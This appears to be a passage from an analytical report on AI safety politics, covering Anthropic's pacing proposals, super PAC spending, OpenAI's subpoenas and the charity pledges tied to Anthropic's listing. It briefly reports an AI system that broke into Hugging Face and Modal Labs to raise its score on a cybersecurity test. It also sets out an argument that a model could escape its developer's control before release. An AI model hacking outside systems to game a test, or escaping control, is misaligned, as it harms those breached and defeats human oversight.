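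In June 2026 Anthropic appeared to move towards the campaigners. Jack Clark and Marina Favaro, who leads the company's research institute, wrote that the world should have the option to slow or pause frontier development if AI began to design its own successors. Clark compared the situation to driving a car with no brake pedal (Quartz, 2026). Noah Giansiracusa, a mathematician at Bentley University, told Scientific American that he did not think their statement was "a genuine call to slow down" (*Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren’t convinced*).

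ControlAI, which campaigns against superintelligence, made much the same complaint in a post whose title denied that Anthropic had called for a pause. Amadori, who works there, argues that Anthropic's proposed law would fail because it restricts the deployment of powerful AI, when the world needs to restrict its development. If a model can escape its developer's control, it may do so during training or internal use, before any regulator has considered its release. Amodei's plan included security standards for labs, but a power to block releases does little to prevent an escape before release.

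Opinion inside the labs shifted further in July, after an AI system broke into the companies Hugging Face and Modal Labs while trying to raise its score on a cybersecurity test. OpenAI paused its model training. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports that some OpenAI researchers signed a petition called "Pacing the Frontier", and that Altman said developers might have to pace their progress so society could adapt. By late September, Amodei, Altman, Hassabis and Musk had all called for slower development.

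Semafor reported in February that the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind had both suggested that no company could slow down without regulation. Anthropic took the same position in its October prospectus. Mowshowitz reads the prospectus as committing Anthropic to let outside evaluators work inside the company, but to adopt the other parts of the slowdown only if they apply to the whole industry. He also notes that Anthropic's business plan centers on using AI to improve AI, and that the company expects to lose to its rivals if it cannot do this.

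Reason raised an objection in the headline of a 2026 article, *AI executives want international regulation. They could just slow down themselves*. Anthropic partly met this objection five weeks after filing the prospectus, when it said it would wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to help improve the next one, and would delay the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks. According to Parekh's *Dario’s ‘Pacing 2.0’, a Speed Limit on AI Building AI* (2026), Amodei wants the law to require a wait of 60 to 90 days.

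Anthropic will slow down a little voluntarily, but it wants a law before it does much more. The gap between the 14-day and 60-day waiting periods roughly indicates how much safety it thinks it can manage while its rivals remain free to race. Amodei still calls a full stop "infeasible and undesirable", because authoritarian states might build AI first and because he thinks people can build it safely. MIRI disagrees that people can build it safely, and no rule on waiting periods would settle that dispute. The proposals were received coolly outside Anthropic, according to Terry's *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* (2026).

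### Super PACs

Leading the Future, a super PAC that supports light AI regulation and a single national rulebook, launched in August 2025. Super PACs can raise and spend unlimited sums on American elections as long as they don't coordinate with candidates. Leading the Future and its affiliates raised $125 million by the end of the year, according to NOTUS. The investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz gave $25 million each. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife, Anna, were also among the largest donors.

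Two former congressmen, the Republican Chris Stewart and the Democrat Brad Carson, founded Public First Action to press for stronger safeguards. Anthropic gave it $20 million in February 2026 and another $20 million in July. The group said in June that it had raised more than $80 million. It is a non-profit that does not have to name its donors, so outsiders cannot tell how much of the rest came from effective altruists.

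Anthropic (2026) says that its $40 million is for public education and policy work and that Public First Action cannot use it to influence elections. The restriction matters less than it seems to, because if Anthropic pays for the group's policy work, the group can put more of its other donors' money into the super PACs tied to it. A week after the first gift, one of these super PACs spent $450,000 on a congressional candidate. Amodei also gave $1 million of his own to a Public First super PAC in May, and Washington Examiner's *Anthropic CEO donated $1 million to AI regulation super PAC* (2026) notes that the super PAC could spend this on campaigns.

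That candidate was Alex Bores, who had co-written the RAISE Act and was running in the Democratic primary for a Manhattan seat. Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million against him and Public First spent about $15 million for him, according to *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026). *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) gives a slightly lower combined total of $21.3 million, or 42% of everything the two networks spent on primaries.

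Bores lost in June to Micah Lasher, who had also campaigned on AI safety. Leading the Future could claim to have beaten the author of a law it opposed, but it did not get an opponent of such laws into the seat. The side with more money in the race also lost.

Both networks then avoided most close races. Sledge found in late October that only 5% of their direct spending had gone to contested general elections, apparently because voters had turned against AI and its data centres. Leading the Future spent $4.8 million, its most on any close race, supporting a Republican Senate candidate in South Carolina, who lost. Most Republicans whom either network supported also lost. Altman had said in October that AI money in politics was clearly not working.

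Anthropic has spent millions to support the kind of policy that EA-funded groups favor, the clearest case of a lab doing so. There is little sign that the money changed who won the elections.

### OpenAI's subpoenas

In 2025, as part of its defence against Elon Musk's lawsuit, OpenAI subpoenaed at least seven non-profits that had criticised the company. They included the Future of Life Institute; Encode, a small group that co-sponsored both of Wiener's bills; and the Midas Project, a watchdog that had criticised OpenAI's restructuring.

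Nathan Calvin, Encode's general counsel, said a sheriff's deputy brought legal papers from OpenAI to his home while he and his wife were having dinner. OpenAI wanted his private messages about SB 53 with legislators and former OpenAI employees, among others. Calvin accused the company of using the lawsuit to intimidate critics while SB 53 was still before the legislature.

Kwon replied that Encode had involved itself in the case by filing a brief on Musk's side. He said OpenAI wanted to know who was funding such groups and whether Musk was behind them, and that subpoenas were a normal part of a lawsuit. Encode said Musk did not fund it. The Future of Life Institute had taken $10 million from him in 2015, long before the dispute.

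OpenAI had a fair reason to ask whether its opponent in court was funding a group that supported him there. It is much harder to see why OpenAI needed messages about SB 53, a bill unrelated to whether the company had betrayed its founders. Such a demand is also a far greater burden on a tiny organisation than on OpenAI. Joshua Achiam, who then led OpenAI's work on its mission, wrote publicly that it did not "seem great", and that he might be risking his career by saying so.

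### The charge of regulatory capture

Regulatory capture happens when companies shape the rules for their industry to suit themselves. In October 2025 David Sacks, then the White House's adviser on AI, accused Anthropic of "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". He blamed the company for a rush of state laws that he said were hurting start-ups.

Amodei replied that start-ups are among Anthropic's most important customers, and that Anthropic had supported SB 53 partly because it exempts companies with less than $500 million in revenue. This is a good answer on SB 53, because a company trying to crush small rivals would not normally support a law that exempts them. Anthropic's record on SB 1047 doesn't fit the charge either, since the company asked for less regulation in that case.

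Sacks made a better argument in July 2026, when critics of Chinese AI were saying that its open models, which anyone can download and modify, rested on stolen American work. He said that treating those models as tainted would severely damage the American open-source ecosystem, and that Anthropic "doesn't want to have the competition", according to *David Sacks Warns Anthropic Doesn't Want Competition* (2026). Anthropic wants the government to curb "distillation", in which a developer trains a model on a stronger model's answers. It cites national security, but such rules would also protect its prices. Legislators can take that commercial interest into account without deciding whether Amodei is sincere.

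In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) makes a related point from the opposite political direction. He agrees that a commercial race makes the risks worse and that regulation can change companies' incentives. But he does not think the industry should police itself, and he points out that Anthropic was winning the race when its chief executive proposed to slow it.

The attacks broadened in September 2026, after Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic over safety had revived calls for regulation. Sacks suggested that Coxon's departure was "orchestrated" (Hallas, 2026, *David Sacks paints AI panic as political ploy for major players*). The next day, Crozier (2026) reported in *Anthropic allies are behind 'independent' groups ringing AI alarm bells* that allies of Anthropic were backing organisations that warned about AI. The Department of War posted the slogan "Americanism, not effective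 altruism". The Trump adviser who wrote the memo circulated in the White House claimed that EA had "built the AI-doom pipeline" (Curi and Caputo, 2026, *Trump allies open new front on Anthropic CEO*).

Coxon gave up his shares and protested on listing day, which would be odd behaviour for someone helping the company. The claim about funding is more accurate, since EA donors fund many of the groups that warn about AI, and some of those donors have held shares in Anthropic. But Jaan Tallinn's Future of Life Institute has proposed a ban on superintelligence that would probably make his Anthropic shares worth much less, which someone scaring the public for profit would not do.

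Anthropic's warnings have also hurt it politically. White House officials advised against a meeting between Trump and Amodei because they considered Amodei "a little too weird". Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, has accused effective altruists of trying to "strong arm" the military, which had quarrelled with Anthropic over the company's limits on military uses of Claude. Anthropic warned investors about political backlash in its prospectus. The company could still gain from regulation eventually, but if profit is its only aim, it has chosen an expensive way to pursue it.

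### The charge that EA money protects Anthropic

Some campaigners think the effective altruism movement is too soft on Anthropic. Holly Elmore, who runs PauseAI US and used to work for an EA organisation, has argued that effective altruists have too many friends, jobs and investments at the company to oppose it properly. On this view, EA-funded groups ask for transparency and testing because Anthropic can accept those demands, and they leave campaigning for a halt to AI development to people with much less money.

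EA-funded groups have asked for rules that Anthropic did not want. The clearest example is the original SB 1047, whose sponsors included a group funded by Open Philanthropy. Anthropic spent the summer of 2024 getting the bill changed. Effective altruists have also criticised Anthropic openly, including in a dispute on the EA Forum about its candour.

This reply addresses open criticism better than it addresses funding. A donor can protect a company without asking anyone to keep quiet, by funding groups that want moderate rules and rejecting those that want the company to stop. But a donor who thought a halt was unrealistic would make the same grants. The applications that EA funders rejected, and the reasons for rejecting them, would help distinguish these motives, though funders rarely publish either.

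## Anthropic's wealth and the groups that scrutinise AI companies

Donors with EA ties put money into Anthropic in its early years. The company listed in November 2026, and its founders and staff may now give much larger sums to groups with EA ties. They have promised a great deal of stock to charity, and some of it will probably go to groups that test AI companies or campaign to have them regulated.

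### What the listing raised

Anthropic sold 980 million shares at $83 each in its public offering, which raised $81.3 billion and valued the company at about $1.5 trillion, according to *'Voluntary, revocable'* (Canelakes, 2026). Google, Microsoft, Nvidia and four other technology companies bought another $26 billion of stock privately. *Anthropic After the IPO* (Zinner, 2026) cites the company's estimate that it will keep about $117 billion after fees, counting extra shares sold by the banks that ran the offering. Anthropic plans to spend this on computing and general business.

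None of that money is for charity. Existing shareholders sold only about $2 billion of their stock, so nearly all the promised donations are still in shares. The stock closed at $97.17 on its first day and at $87.64 two trading days later, cutting the value of those shares by about a tenth.

| Source of the gift | Value at $83 a share | Where it stood in late November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Founders' pledge | $112 billion | Promised, but not legally binding |
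| Anthropic Public Benefit Fund | $70 billion | Shares moved to a company that Anthropic owns |
| Staff pledges | About $20 billion | Promised |
| Company match | About $46 billion | Shares reserved by Anthropic |

The total is roughly $250 billion. The Associated Press's *Anthropic commits 5% of its stock to a new 'public benefit' fund* (2026) reports that in October Anthropic said about 20% of its shares would go to the "public good". That is slightly more than these estimates imply.

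The seven founders together hold about 1.69 billion shares, as Sataua (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s founders’ 80% giving pledge could be worth nearly $80 billion*. The 80% they have pledged comes to 1.35 billion shares, worth $112 billion at the listing price, or an average of $16 billion per founder. But the pledges are "voluntary, revocable expressions" of intent, according to the prospectus, and the founders have not decided when they will give, how much at a time or to whom.

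The Public Benefit Fund holds 846.8 million shares, 5% of the company. According to Anthropic's *Investing in the public benefit* (2026), the board may add another 2% each time the company's value rises 50% above a baseline. If the baseline is the listing price, as TechCrunch reported, the first increase could come at $124.50 a share. Anthropic set the fund up as a limited liability company rather than a charity so that it could switch between kinds of giving. It has ruled out using the fund's stock for lobbying or political donations. Anthropic owns the fund outright, so it still controls the shares, and it has published neither a timetable for giving nor full rules on who decides.

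### How the staff match works

About half of Anthropic's roughly 5,300 employees take part in its donation programme. They pledge shares to charities of their choice, and the company matches the pledges three to one for longer-serving staff and one to one for newer staff.

Suppose two employees each own $1 million of stock. The first, hired by 2024, gives half of it and Anthropic adds $1.5 million, so charity receives $2 million. The second, hired later, can give $250,000, which Anthropic matches with another $250,000, so charity receives $500,000, a quarter as much.

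Anthropic funds the match with stock rather than cash, so other shareholders bear the cost by ending up with a slightly smaller stake in the company. In *Anthropic's Big Charity Bill for Shareholders*, Weinberg reports that Anthropic showed prospective investors this cost as a non-cash expense. The company had reserved more than 550 million shares for pledges that staff made before 30 September, according to *Anthropic's Record IPO Could Route $156 Billion to Charity* (Faisal, 2026), which relays TechCrunch's figures. At the listing price, those shares are worth about $46 billion, which is 3% of the company and more than half of what the public offering raised.

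The amount staff have pledged is less certain. TechCrunch used the reserved shares to estimate it at $23 billion, at about $95 a share. At $83 a share, the estimate would be $20 billion.

### When charities will see the money

Most shareholders must wait up to 180 days after the listing to sell, though the wait could end earlier, when Anthropic reports its results for the first quarter of 2027. Many employees can't sell or give away most of their shares until spring 2027. The founders may have to wait a year, though they could sell some of their shares after about 180 days.

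A completed gift can then stay for years in a donor-advised fund, an account run by a sponsoring charity. The donor hands over the shares, takes the tax deduction immediately and recommends grants later. These accounts have no minimum yearly payout, so an employee could give $500,000 in May 2027, collect the match and leave the $2 million in the account until 2035.

Anthropic works with several providers of such accounts, including Daffy. Daffy's chief executive, Adam Nash, expects people in AI to give faster than earlier generations of rich donors did, as Pollard (2026) reports in *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall*. Nash has an interest in saying so, but Benjamin Soskis, a historian of philanthropy, also expects the sense of danger around AI to lead these donors to give sooner. David Callahan, who edits Inside Philanthropy, told Transformer that the very rich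 tend to give modestly at first because they are busy, but he thinks Anthropic's people will follow through eventually.

By late November the founders, the staff and the company had pledged about $250 billion, and some $70 billion of that had been transferred, all of it to Anthropic's own fund. There is no public record of any of this money reaching a working charity. Staff may have given some privately, since Anthropic let current and former employees sell up to $6 billion of shares in February. The company has also made smaller gifts outside the fund. In November it pledged $50 million to a donor-advised fund for Bay Area non-profits, and the first $500,000 went to a food bank, two groups that help homeless people and a firefighters' toy programme.

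Some charities have particular reason not to spend this money before it arrives, because in 2022 they counted on grants from Sam Bankman-Fried's Future Fund that never came. Jeff Kaufman, who runs a biosecurity project and wrote about the coming donations in December 2025, argues that a crash in Anthropic's value would shrink future gifts from its staff but not undo those already made, because the staff earned their shares legitimately. FTX's bankruptcy, by contrast, let its creditors demand grants back.

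### Not every gift is an EA gift

Torres predicted in September that the listing would bring "billions and billions of dollars to EA", and argued that this should worry people. The forecast could come true even if most of the donors have nothing to do with the movement. Staff pledges and the match come to about $66 billion at the listing price, so EA charities would receive about $6.6 billion if they got a tenth of it.

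Not every gift from an Anthropic employee is an EA gift. About 2,600 people are in the donation programme, which can turn a $1 gift into $4. That gives employees a good reason to join even if they have never heard of cause prioritization and only want to give to their old school.

The founders' plans don't appear to follow EA rankings closely either. Jared Kaplan remembers discussing with Dario Amodei, when both were doctoral students, which charitable causes could do the most good. Effective altruists ask the same question, but people who ask it don't necessarily reach EA conclusions. When Amodei explained the pledge in January 2026, he wrote about inequality and warned of "a level of wealth concentration that will break society". The US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, has said that at least one founder will soon donate to Trump Accounts, a savings programme for American children. Effective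 altruists would normally expect the same money to do far more good in a poor country. Anthropic has said its Public Benefit Fund might make large donations to traditional non-profits or pay money directly to "specific populations", and its main example is workers whose jobs AI disrupts.

Faisal names GiveWell, the EA fund adviser Longview Philanthropy, AI safety research and global health as likely recipients. Much of this giving would have no bearing on Anthropic, because GiveWell's top charities mostly provide goods such as malaria medicine, bednets and vaccines. GiveDirectly, which sends cash to poor households, has raised investment to supply more of them with the mobile phones they need to receive the money. The head of Wild Animal Initiative, which funds research on wild animal welfare, has been in touch with a couple of Anthropic employees.

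The prospect of so much money changes what other donors should do now. Kaufman reasoned that if charities he supports will soon be rich, his donations do more good before that happens than after. His reasoning applies the usual EA assumption of diminishing returns to the timing of donations.

Torres's worry is partly about how the movement behaved when it was last rich. Effective Ventures, the parent charity of the Centre for Effective Altruism, spent $18.5 million on a mansion in Oxfordshire that it used for conferences, and Torres says most of the movement learned of the purchase from a critical tweet. The complaint about secrecy is fair, but the price was a small fraction of what EA donors have given to global health, so the purchase is weak evidence of where most of the new money would go.

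### Coefficient Giving expands

Coefficient Giving, which gave OpenAI $30 million under its former name, Open Philanthropy, is preparing for these donors. It invites people who want to give more than $250,000 a year to join funds for particular causes, such as AI safety or malaria, so they don't have to choose each grant. Pollard puts the total it has directed since 2014 at more than $8 billion, about twice the figure in Coefficient Giving's own history from a year earlier. Different ways of counting may explain part of the difference.

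In July 2026 Coefficient Giving raised its commitment to GiveWell to $1 billion, partly because it expected "considerably more future funding for this kind of work". Its chief executive, Alexander Berger, said the organisation might grow a lot but would not be "overwhelmingly dominant". Whether he is right depends on how many of the new donors would rather let Coefficient Giving choose where their money goes than choose for themselves.

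Its main funders, Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna, moved their Anthropic shares to a non-profit in early 2025 so that they would not profit personally, according to the *New York Times* article quoted in *One of Anthropic’s Biggest I.P.O. Winners Feels a Bit Uneasy* (Jacobine, 2026). The stake is worth billions of dollars. On listing day, Moskovitz said that they had invested "to promote safety, not racing", and that Anthropic and its rivals should slow down.

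Moskovitz was a non-voting observer on Anthropic's board, which supports this account of his motives, but the role evidently did not give him enough influence to slow the company down.

The transfer removes the couple's personal gain but not every conflict of interest, because the non-profit still has more to give away if Anthropic's shares rise. The couple's spokesman would not name the non-profit, so outsiders can't check whether it funds groups that scrutinise Anthropic.

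### Watchdogs that depend on the company's shareholders

A group that evaluates an AI company, or campaigns for rules on it, has a conflict of interest if it relies on donors whose wealth depends on that company. Suppose an evaluator expects a gift of Anthropic shares worth $10 million. If its report delays an important model and the share price drops by 10%, the evaluator loses $1 million. Donors can remove this problem by selling the shares first and giving cash. But if they still own other shares, the evaluator knows that a damaging report might lead them to support a different group next year.

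For campaign groups, the bigger risk is that donors will overlook those that want to halt advanced AI development. The publication Transformer predicts that Anthropic's staff will favour groups that evaluate models, do alignment research or design moderate rules, and will give very little to PauseAI and MIRI.

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy calls for outside reviewers with no financial interest in the company. Holden Karnofsky wrote in a LessWrong post, quoted by Transformer, that many Anthropic employees "are socially integrated into the AI safety community" and could become a major source of donations for possible reviewers. A reviewer might own no Anthropic stock and still get half its budget from people who do. The policy will need to specify whether that counts as a financial interest. The company's trustees, who approve some of the reviewers, could start by asking for a list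 of donors.

METR, whose staff devised the idea behind that policy, has the clearest rules of the groups Transformer asked. It refuses money from AI companies, from their executives and from "people we work directly with on major risk management decisions". It says it is usually stricter in practice and has turned down donations to protect its "actual and perceived impartiality". The written rule still seems to allow donations from an ordinary Anthropic engineer. It is also unclear how METR would treat an employee's donation made through an intermediary such as Longview Philanthropy, which already funds it.

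Other groups have looser rules or have published none. Epoch AI, which tracks AI progress, accepts money from large labs. As of March 2026, the Center for AI Safety, the research group FAR AI and MIRI had published no policy on donations from lab employees. They may not have accepted any, and Anthropic's staff are unlikely to favour MIRI. But these groups would find it easier to write a policy now than after someone offers them a large donation. Transformer's publisher, the Tarbell Center for AI Journalism, refuses personal donations from employees of frontier labs, although it takes money from Coefficient Giving and Longview.

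Leif Wenar, a Stanford philosopher and long-standing critic of effective altruism, told Transformer that paying people to hold you accountable is always risky. He thinks the watchdogs will struggle to resist competitive pressure unless the whole industry has to answer to someone. Yet he would be "very enthusiastic" if Anthropic's staff spent their money on improving their own industry, because they know it best. He also trusts most of them to keep their pledges. Torres is less sure, and says "value drift", in which people gradually lose their ideals, has already happened to leading effective altruists.

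The usual defence of taking the money is that hardly anyone else offers it. Coefficient Giving admitted in October 2025 that it supplied "a concentrated share" of the philanthropic money for AI safety, and asked other funders to "correct our blind spots and make new bets". A watchdog that refused donations from everyone at Anthropic might become more dependent on Coefficient Giving, whose main funders helped to start Anthropic. On this view, several hundred donors at a lab are better than one large foundation, especially if the donors disagree with one another.

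This argument is good for a small group that would otherwise close, but weaker for an established evaluator, since METR has turned donations down and still found other funders. Several hundred donors are also less independent of each other than they seem if they all own the same stock and take advice from the same few organisations.

Rules about money cannot remove the blind spots that many evaluators and lab employees share because they came through the same fellowships and fear the same dangers. Refusing donations would, however, keep evaluators eligible for official work. Under the law Anthropic has proposed, a regulator could reasonably decide that a group that depends on gifts from the company's staff is not independent enough to evaluate it.
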